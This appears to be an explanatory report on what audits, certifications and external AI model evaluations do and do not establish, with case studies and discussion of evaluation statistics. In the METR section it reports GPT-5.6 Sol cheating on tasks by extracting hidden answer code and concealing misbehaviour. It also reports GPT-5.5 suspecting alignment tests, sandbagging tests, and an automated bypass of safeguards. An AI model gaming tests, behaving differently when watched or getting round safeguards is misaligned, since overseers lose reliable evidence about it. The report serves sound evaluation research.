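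On 16 December Mazars stopped producing proof-of-reserves reports for all its crypto clients and removed the Binance report from its website. Fox Business' *Accounting firm that issued proof of reserves report for Binance halts service* quotes its reason, "concerns regarding the way these reports are understood by the public". Mazars told NPR (2022) that the reports were neither assurance nor an audit opinion, which it had also said on 7 December with little effect.

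Binance did not collapse, and nobody has shown that Mazars' figures were wrong. Readers who took the report for an audit were lucky that the reserves held up. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to US charges that included failing to run a proper anti-money-laundering programme, which Mazars' ten procedures did not cover, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

### The regulators' warning

In *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), staff of the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, warned investors that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits and give them no "meaningful assurance". They pointed out that an exchange might have borrowed the coins it showed the accountants. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 100,000 bitcoin and has only 90,000. If it borrows 12,000 on the morning of the check and returns them the next day, the accountants can accurately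 report that it held 102,000, even though it is still 10,000 short of what it owes.

The staff also said that the procedures probably ignore what the exchange owes. That was only partly true of Mazars' work, which counted the bitcoin owed to customers. Such a report has some value, because an exchange that had spent its customers' bitcoin would have had to borrow or cheat to pass. But it is useful only to readers who know which questions it leaves open, and the public versions omitted those questions.

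In a bulletin, SEC staff also warned investors about names such as "GAAP audit" for work that does not follow the PCAOB's standards, and about companies boasting of "successful" audits.

### Assurance for stablecoins

Stablecoins are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar, so holders want to know that the issuer has the money. Tether, the largest issuer, published accountants' reports on its reserves for years while promising a full audit. In August 2026, it announced that it had finally received one (Kharif, 2026, *Crypto firm Tether says KPMG completes long-promised audit*).

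The United States now regulates these checks under the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which sets rules for stablecoin issuers and leaves the details to several agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on 21 October 2026, effective 18 January 2027. According to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026), the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the credit union regulator had only proposed theirs by then.

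Under the OCC's rule, issuers must always hold reserves worth at least as much as their coins in circulation. They must also report each month what is in the reserves, and their executives must certify compliance, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). Issuers with more than $50 billion of coins outstanding must publish audited accounts unless they already report to the SEC. Dechert's *GENIUS Act* explains that the OCC's February proposal also called for a registered accounting firm to examine each monthly report and for the issuer to publish the result.

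Auditors have asked for clearer terms. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) asked the FDIC to specify that the monthly examinations give reasonable assurance, and to consider a yearly report on issuers' internal controls, according to its *Audit Insider* (2026). EY (2026) asked the OCC to define what the monthly report covers and to recommend a monthly examination of controls. Both proposals would bring auditors more work, but they address a weakness in the monthly examinations. An issuer with enough dollars on 31 January could have had too few on 17 January. The OCC may see the shortfall in weekly confidential reports, but holders won't. An examination of controls would give holders some evidence about the days between reporting dates.

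These checks have one clear advantage over Binance's, which is that the law sets what the accountants examine, whereas Binance agreed its own list of procedures with Mazars. The Act also forbids issuers to claim that the government guarantees or insures their coins, which directly addresses overselling.

### The Ali Enterprises factory

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. Liberation News, an activist paper, reported that locked doors and barred windows had trapped them. Twenty-two days earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers child labour, wages, and health and safety.

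Social Accountability International (SAI), an American non-profit, writes SA8000. A related organisation, SAAS, accredits the companies that certify factories against it, and RINA was one of them. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, RINA never visited the factory. It subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, a local company that SAAS had not accredited and that approved an unusually high share of Pakistani factories. RI&CA did the work in June and July, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August. The Clean Clothes Campaign has campaigned against RINA over the fire, but SAI's *Q & A* gives the same date for the certificate.

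The factory's main customer was the German clothing chain KiK. In *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), KiK said that an independent firm had audited and re-audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety problems remained. It also mentioned the new certificate and said it had placed its orders "in doubtlessness and good faith". KiK wrote this while facing criticism over the deaths, and a certificate only three weeks old cannot have influenced many of its orders. But the statement shows that the company took a run of good reports to mean the factory was safe.

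If the factory staged each inspection, four good reports gave little more assurance than one, just as testing more invoices does not help an auditor who cannot recognise a forged one. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. This is one man's account, given after a disaster, but the trick he describes is familiar.

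RINA says that the factory complied with SA8000 at the time of the audit but had stopped complying by the time of the fire, about two months later. If so, the problem was partly one of scope, because the inspection covered a few days and the certificate was meant to last much longer. A manager can take down extinguishers or lock a door in an afternoon. The barred windows and shortage of exits are harder to explain this way, since they are unlikely to have all been added in two months. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. No safety inspector could have predicted arson, but a proper inspection checks whether people can escape a fire, however it starts.

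Carelessness therefore seems the best explanation, but the public evidence does not settle it. Labour groups complained in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* that SAI and SAAS would not release the auditors' findings. Outsiders had the certificate but not the audit report, so they could not see what RI&CA had checked or missed.

After the fire, RINA suspended its SA8000 work in Pakistan and SAAS opened an investigation. On the fire's sixth anniversary, eight human rights, labour and consumer organisations complained about RINA to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA*, 2018). They alleged that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect safety and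 labour abuses.

### PIP's breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. Manufacturers need a CE mark to sell medical devices in the European Union, and for implants, an approved private company called a notified body had to assess the manufacturer first. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland.

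TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. PIP told TÜV Rheinland that it used an approved medical silicone, but it filled many of the implants with its own cheaper gel, made from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted ordering his staff to hide this from the inspectors. According to the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It never inspected PIP's business records or had any implants tested.

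Surgeons and patients mostly saw only the CE mark that PIP put on each product, which patients could easily take to mean that somebody had tested the implant. In March 2010, after reports that PIP implants were rupturing, French regulators inspected the factory, discovered the gel and stopped the sales. In late 2011 the French government advised women to have the implants removed. A European scientific committee later found that the implants ruptured more often than other brands, but found no convincing evidence that the gel caused serious disease. In 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

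Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the certifier's duties were. In February 2017 it ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It added that if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations.

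The court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, though national law decides whether a patient can claim damages when they do it badly. This is a more generous starting point for claimants than *Caparo* gave investors who had relied on audited accounts. That June, Germany's Federal Court of Justice still dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing had shown that TÜV Rheinland had reason to be suspicious.

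A French commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and ordered interim payments to about 1,700 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, accepting that TÜV Rheinland had done what the rules required. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court, which found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in how it did the check, and not only that the check was too narrow.

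### Which failures come from scope

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether reading and understanding the full report would have helped. Binance's customers would have learned that Mazars had looked at bitcoin on one day, using steps Binance had agreed to, and had declined to give an opinion. They could then have decided how much comfort to take from that. KiK would have gained much less from reading the scope of SA8000, because it included health and safety. A careful reader therefore had good reason to think somebody had checked the exits.

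PIP's patients are an intermediate case. A patient who knew that TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's procedures and tested no implants would have trusted the CE mark less. But she could still have assumed that the inspectors would notice if PIP was buying the wrong silicone, and the French and German courts disagreed about whether she was entitled to assume that.

| | Did the checkers look at too little? | Did they do the work badly? | Did others oversell the result? |
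|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, from the chief executive to the headlines |
| Ali Enterprises | In part, since a few days stood for a long period | Probably, though RINA denies it | Little, since the certificate itself claimed compliance |
| PIP | Yes, with no tests and only announced visits | Yes according to the Paris court, no according to the German one | In effect, since patients saw the CE mark without its scope |

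Only the outer two columns show false assurance caused by limited scope. In the middle column, the report covers what the reader needs but is unreliable, as EY's reports on Wirecard were. The remedy for unreliable reports is to supervise certifiers, make them liable to the people they are meant to protect, and publish their findings so that others can catch mistakes. Stating on the certificate that inspectors visited on only three days would not have made the Karachi factory safer.

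The European Union widened its checks on medical devices after the PIP case. Its 2017 medical devices regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. A manufacturer would find it much harder to hide industrial silicone from an unannounced inspector who took an implant away to a laboratory. But a patient still cannot tell from the CE mark whether anyone has ever tested an implant like hers.

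## What external evaluations of AI models establish

A company that wants to use an AI model has much the same problem as a patient looking at a CE mark. Developers often announce that outside experts have tested a new model, but few buyers know what the experts did. Suppose Tarn Bicycles wants to use Orrin, a model from an invented developer called Halden, to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. Halden mentions an independent evaluation on its website. Tarn's IT manager should look for gaps in that evaluation, as he did with Marlow Cloud's SOC 2 report.

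In an external AI evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests a model, often before release. Two of the best-known evaluators are METR, an American non-profit that measures how much work models can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as hacking.

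### From contract to published summary

An evaluation usually starts with a confidential contract. OpenAI published extracts from some of its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's written approval before publishing their findings. A model's outputs, and anything evaluators discover by using it, are confidential until OpenAI releases the model to the public. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and the computing credit to run them.

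The developer supplies a version of the model and decides how much access evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its replies. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal calculations. With white-box access, they can see all of these calculations and retrain the model.

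Developers sometimes give evaluators more than black-box access. They may provide a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them. They may also let evaluators see the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

The time external evaluators have to test a model before release ranges from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

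Some evaluators run their own tests, while others review the developer's. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible to see what a criminal could achieve. Few outside laboratories could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and changed some of them in response. OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on realistic tasks from their own field and score how much it helps.

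After the evaluators write up their findings, the developer reviews the draft and usually puts a summary in the system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The evaluators may also publish a longer account.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) followed this pattern when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of the model and a "railfree" version that presumably lacked some safeguards. It also provided the chain of thought, a guide to setting up its coding tool, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had accepted the same conditions for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

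METR set the model a collection of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model would complete half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with the attempts in which it caught the model cheating:

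| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. METR based this conclusion largely on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI. The judgement may well be right, but an evaluator that relies on the developer's figures because its own test failed gives less independent evidence than a reader would expect.

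METR mainly tested what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, not whether it tended to behave as its developers intended, though it did notice the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that this misbehaviour was easy to see, since OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. But a later model that appeared to misbehave much less might only have learned to hide it. METR says evaluators cannot rule this out by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

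METR also warns that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. This gives some reassurance about METR's report, but Tarn's IT manager cannot know whether another evaluator gave in to pressure from Halden or abandoned a report that Halden would not approve.

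### Checking what a developer says about itself

Evaluators have also begun to review developers' own risk assessments. In August 2026 Anthropic produced a report on the risks from its models, and METR reviewed two sections of it under different terms.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Such a review can find bad reasoning but is unlikely to find a false statement. Pell & Croft would be in the same position if they reviewed Tarn's emissions figure by reading only the page it appeared on.

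For the November review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

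Outside evaluators can therefore disagree with a developer in public, but readers cannot always check the basis of the disagreement. METR published a longer report at the same time, on AI research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". Readers have to trust METR about these findings, as Tarn's shareholders have to trust Pell & Croft about the audit file. The difference is that a regulator can inspect the audit file.

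### What most evaluators get

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed external assessments as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. System cards often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Neither developers nor evaluators usually described in detail the kinds of attack or accident they were worried about.

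They also found that evaluations were one-off, and that developers often updated their systems without letting evaluators test the new version. Most tests examined models and ignored how companies made decisions, protected their secrets or responded to incidents. Participation was voluntary, only a few developers took part, and evaluators depended on those developers' goodwill.

The paper has more than 40 authors, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, so some of them were describing the limits of their own work. They want much stricter audits of AI developers, and the lead author's institute exists to promote such audits. This gives them a reason to describe current practice as weak, but the published contract terms and METR's caveats support them on most points.

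Some of this improved in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which tests of public models miss. However, it covered only one month, and METR's November review concerned models that were nearly four months old. The main improvements also come from one evaluator. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

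### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

An accurate evaluation can still mislead if someone examines one part of a developer's work correctly and then treats the result as a conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four versions, each of which could affect Halden.

Portfolio blindness is the mistake of examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. Halden's evaluators might find that the public version of Orrin is safe, while Halden's engineers use a more powerful unreleased version that can change the company's own code. A buyer who reads that Halden's model is safe may not realise that Halden has several models.

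Configuration drift occurs when the system changes after the test. An AI product includes the model, its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can use. Halden could loosen a filter in September and still cite an evaluation from June, because the model had not changed. Tarn will also cause some drift by letting Orrin issue refunds, a power the evaluators did not test if they tested Orrin as a chatbot.

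Brundage and colleagues call the third error non-compositional safety, meaning that a system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. Orrin might refuse every openly criminal request, but in Tarn's shop it could read a false complaint, look up the order and send the money without any single step looking suspicious. The error can also work in the other direction, since a model with dangerous abilities may do little harm inside a system with strong controls.

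The last error, a boundary mismatch, concerns security. Halden may protect Orrin's public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run Orrin without the safeguards that the evaluators tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI developers.

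They conclude that auditors should study the company as a whole. Financial auditors do something similar, since Pell & Croft give an opinion on all of Tarn's accounts. But the right scope depends on the reader's question. A government worried about stolen weights needs to know about the whole of Halden. Tarn's IT manager mainly needs a test of Orrin with the settings and tools that Tarn will use, and a broad company audit might not include one.

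### No failures in 520 tries

Suppose the evaluators did test the right version of Orrin, and it refused all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public test. A model that fails once in every 10,000 requests would usually do the same, so this result would not justify Halden reporting a failure rate of zero.

The arithmetic is the same as for an auditor's sample with no errors. A failure rate above about 0.57% would produce 520 refusals in a row less than 5% of the time, so 0.57% is the 95% upper bound. The auditors' shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size gives almost the same figure, 0.58%. A failure rate just under the bound would mean more than 5,000 failures in a million such requests.

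*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on automated AI evaluation, reports that none of 20 components set off a false alarm in a trial where there was nothing to find. It gives an upper limit of about 14% for the false-alarm rate, rather than a rate of zero.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other, because developers often claim to have halved a harm. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower rate. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero means it is strong evidence for the lower rate.

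Suppose Tarn's IT manager starts out thinking that the two rates are equally likely, and then learns that Orrin refused all 520 requests:

| Failure rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | His new belief in the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
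| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

A clean result is strong evidence about common harms, since it lowers Kaur's probability of a 1% failure rate from 50% to 7%. It barely distinguishes a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one, and it is almost useless for rarer harms. The value of safety tests therefore depends on how rare the harm is, and on this basis Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

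Testing more requests helps, but the number needed soon becomes impractical. Evaluators who want less than a 5% chance of passing a model with a 1% failure rate need 299 requests. For a rate of 0.1% they need about 3,000, and for 0.01% about 30,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Kaur takes 100,000 requests as a practical ceiling and calculates that, for harms rarer than about one in 70,000, even this many clean results could not halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one.

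A single failure can be more informative than a clean result. If the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, one failure in 520 tries would raise the IT manager's belief in the higher rate from 50% to 61%, while a clean result would lower it only to 44%. Kaur points out that this reverses for common harms, where the clean result is the stronger evidence. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 tries, so even one failure would lower his belief in that rate, to 13%.

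### What the calculation takes for granted

The bound assumes that the 520 requests are independent. Test-writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If the requests come in families of 25 and the replies within a family are only weakly correlated (0.1), the 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

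Evaluators also need to say what they counted. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Users receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate of bad ones from the published numbers. In a preliminary look at nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tries.

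The test requests must also resemble those the model will receive. Kaur compared two widely used test sets with about 9,000 real conversations with chatbots, and found that the test requests were about three times as similar to one another as they were to real ones. These can still be good tests, because their writers were trying to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, but a clean result is weak evidence of how Orrin will handle Tarn's customers. The calculation also assumes that whoever scores the replies can recognise a harmful one, just as an auditor's sample works only if the auditor can recognise a forged invoice.

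Kaur is the sole author, works at a security company's research lab, and assumes the failure rates instead of measuring them. The mathematics behind the bound dates from 1983, and anyone can check it with a calculator. The broad result, that tests of this size work for common harms but fall far short for rare ones, is much more certain than the exact percentages for any real model.

### Passing because the test was weak

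Some models pass safety evaluations because they are not capable enough to cause harm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate phones, divides their behaviour at risky moments into safe actions, unsafe actions and no useful action. If an agent acts safely 60 times out of 100, acts unsafely 10 times and gets stuck 30 times, an evaluator who counts only the harm will report that it was harmless 90% of the time, although it made a safe choice only 60% of the time. A more capable version might not get stuck, and the evaluation does not show what it would do instead.

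Evaluators can also stop a test too early. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI tested models' ability to attack simulated computer networks. Giving a model ten times as much text to work with improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest budget AISI tried. OpenAI says a score obtained this way is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

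The same applies to tests of safeguards. AISI's experts found one way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, and they automated it with OpenAI's coding tool. Evaluators who had simply typed in the requests might have reported that the safeguards held. Models may also behave differently when tested, which would make a clean result weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

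Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a long list of fixed requests. In Kaur's example, an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed test comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean replies to provide as much evidence.

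These success rates are invented for illustration, and evaluators rarely know the real ones. Evaluators could estimate them by running the same campaign on a model they know to be dangerous. Pell & Croft could similarly slip a few forged delivery notes into a pile and see whether their staff noticed. Kaur says developers often have such reference models but almost never report how well the tests do against them.

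### Which engagement is the closest match

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol has the same three parties as an attestation. OpenAI is responsible for the model, METR examines it, and the public and OpenAI's customers are the intended users. The other elements match less well:

| | Audit of Tarn's accounts | Agreed-upon procedures | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The auditors, under professional standards | The client, in agreement with the practitioner | METR, using the version and access that OpenAI supplied |
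| What they measure against | Accounting rules | The agreed steps | METR's own tasks and OpenAI's own safety thresholds |
| Access | All relevant information and unrestricted access to staff | Whatever the steps require | The model, its chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire |
| Independence | Required | Not required, but the report must disclose whether any rules apply | METR took no payment and disclosed OpenAI's right of approval |
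| Result | An opinion with reasonable assurance | Facts that a second firm should be able to reproduce | Three unreliable estimates and a judgement about risk |

Evaluations of this kind most resemble agreed-upon procedures. Evaluators report the results of specific tests on a specific version of a model, and readers must decide whether those results answer their question. METR's note on independence serves the same purpose as the disclosure accountants must make in an agreed-upon procedures report.

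External evaluations only partly resemble agreed-upon procedures. Evaluators usually design their own tests, which makes the tests harder to manipulate than the procedures Binance agreed with Mazars. But a second evaluator might not reproduce the findings, since METR's own estimate changed from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it treated cheating. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, warns that the abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure. METR also judges whether the model is dangerous, whereas accountants carrying out agreed-upon procedures are not allowed to give a conclusion.

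Although that judgement can make an evaluation sound like limited assurance, limited assurance would have required METR to investigate in depth until it settled the doubt about its main measurement, which it could not do with the data it had.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's report are closer to limited assurance, because Anthropic had made a statement about its own risks and METR gave a conclusion on it. The October review fell short of limited assurance, since even a limited engagement normally involves questioning staff and comparing figures. The November review probably went further than many limited assurance engagements do. Brundage and colleagues describe an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which they call limited assurance.

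Running more of these tests would not by itself make them equivalent to an audit. Auditors can give reasonable assurance from a modest sample because they are looking only for misstatements large enough to matter. For the worst harms from AI, a failure rate of one in 100,000 requests could be material, and evaluators would need about 300,000 independent requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such failure. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, a developer has to rely on evidence other than tests that found no failures, and say what that evidence is.

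## Whether AI evaluations are read as safety certifications, and what would prevent it

Tarn's IT manager could work out how little a clean result shows about rare harms, but only if Halden published the number of tests. Most people see only a sentence on a website or in the news saying that outsiders examined the model. Its wording can shift from "was tested by" towards "was found safe" without anyone lying.

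### How the wording drifts

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". They also announced the release of an internal review and an independent one by METR. They did not claim that METR agreed, so the announcement was fair, but somebody who reads only that may assume that METR checked and approved the conclusion.

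In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. PulseAugur, a news site whose summaries are written by a language model, ran a headline saying that METR "finds" the sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis. The more accurate summary below it said that METR generally agreed with Anthropic but worried that Claude might notice when it was being tested and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

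METR would have had to measure the risk to find that it was low, but in this review it examined Anthropic's argument, with access to an unredacted copy. Similarly, Pell & Croft could read Tarn's memo on warranty costs and agree with its conclusion without counting the returned bicycles. PulseAugur's headline is a mild case because the outlet is minor and the headline did include a reservation.

A review from May shows how an accurate summary could mislead. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It would be true to write that METR agreed the risk was very low, but METR also called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this" and said that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Since the model's release, METR had been persuaded by its own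 tests and by the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. METR also criticized Anthropic for counting one missing answer as a "no" and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before taking it over completely. An accountant in METR's position might report that Tarn's profit figure was probably right but that Tarn's records did not show it, and shareholders would want to know both.

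Developers can also describe outside testing generously. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that external evaluations "help validate safety claims". That is a stronger description than METR gave of its own work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not want taken for formal oversight. OpenAI was more careful in its May 2026 guidance for evaluators, where it defined an evaluation as a particular test or measurement and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim.

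Lawmakers have an incentive to promise more than evaluations provide. When California passed SB 813, a law on AI auditors, the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, quoted him as saying that it established independent evaluations to "help ensure that the technology remains safe and beneficial". An evaluation can help if it finds a fault and the developer fixes it. But the law does not require developers to have an evaluation or act on one, and it requires the state to declare that it endorses no AI system.

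According to an apparently automated summary by Citizen Portal, campaigner Rob Ellerveld told a hearing on a related bill that registered auditors could give the public the same kind of confidence in AI that it has in audited accounts. If they did, the public would probably misunderstand AI audits in the same ways it misunderstands financial audits, and it would have less experience to correct those misunderstandings.

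People can also read an evaluation as worse news than it is. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how OpenAI reported GPT-4o's persuasive ability. OpenAI rated the model "Medium" risk for persuasion, but the accompanying text explained that its writing had only marginally crossed the line from low risk and that its voice was still low risk. Samadi argues that readers pick up the label more easily than the qualification.

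Samadi also warns that if a developer highlights only the results with safeguards switched on, readers may attribute to the model safety that comes from the filters around it. Tarn would make this mistake if it read a good result for Orrin with the safeguards on and then ran the model through a cheaper service without Halden's filters.

These examples show what people wrote, and Samadi's essay also analyzes documents, so neither shows what readers believed. If people read AI evaluations the way most of them read auditors' reports, looking only for a clean opinion and perhaps a firm's name, they will notice that METR was involved and that nothing alarming happened.

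### Tests of what a model is inclined to do

The results of alignment assessments are probably the easiest to read too much into. These assessments test whether a model tends to behave as its developers intend, not what it is able to do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that developers present them as more reliable than they are. One reason for caution is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

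OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would answer questions badly on purpose when it understood that high scores might lead people to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. It did not, scoring 100% on two versions of this test and 99.6% on a separate test for strategic deception. But in 52% of the samples where high scores carried this threat, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test.

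We can't tell from the test whether GPT-5.5 answered honestly because it is honest or because it suspected that somebody was checking.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but always behaves when it suspects a test. If it recognises 52% of tests, 100 tests will reveal about five cases of misbehaviour instead of ten. If it recognises every test, even 5,000 tests will reveal none, just as a larger sample does not help auditors who cannot recognise a forgery.

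OpenAI accepts part of this. It gives METR and Apollo access to a model's reasoning where they need it to look for deception, and it argues that publishing the 52% figure beside the good scores gives readers more to judge by. It also concedes that its guidance does not settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, and that this needs more work. These are reasonable replies to a technical reader, but the concession is in a footnote, and a buyer who hears only that Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deception and found little will not see it.

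### What the new laws ask auditors to conclude

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier model developers. The comparable laws in California and New York require only disclosure, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

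The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result.

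Under the Act, an auditor mostly checks whether a company followed a framework that the company wrote itself. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether any model is safe. If Halden promised to test Orrin's hacking ability with 50 questions and did so, the auditor could report compliance even if most experts would have wanted 5,000. The Act limits this problem a little by requiring frameworks to cover ten subjects, including how the company uses national and international standards.

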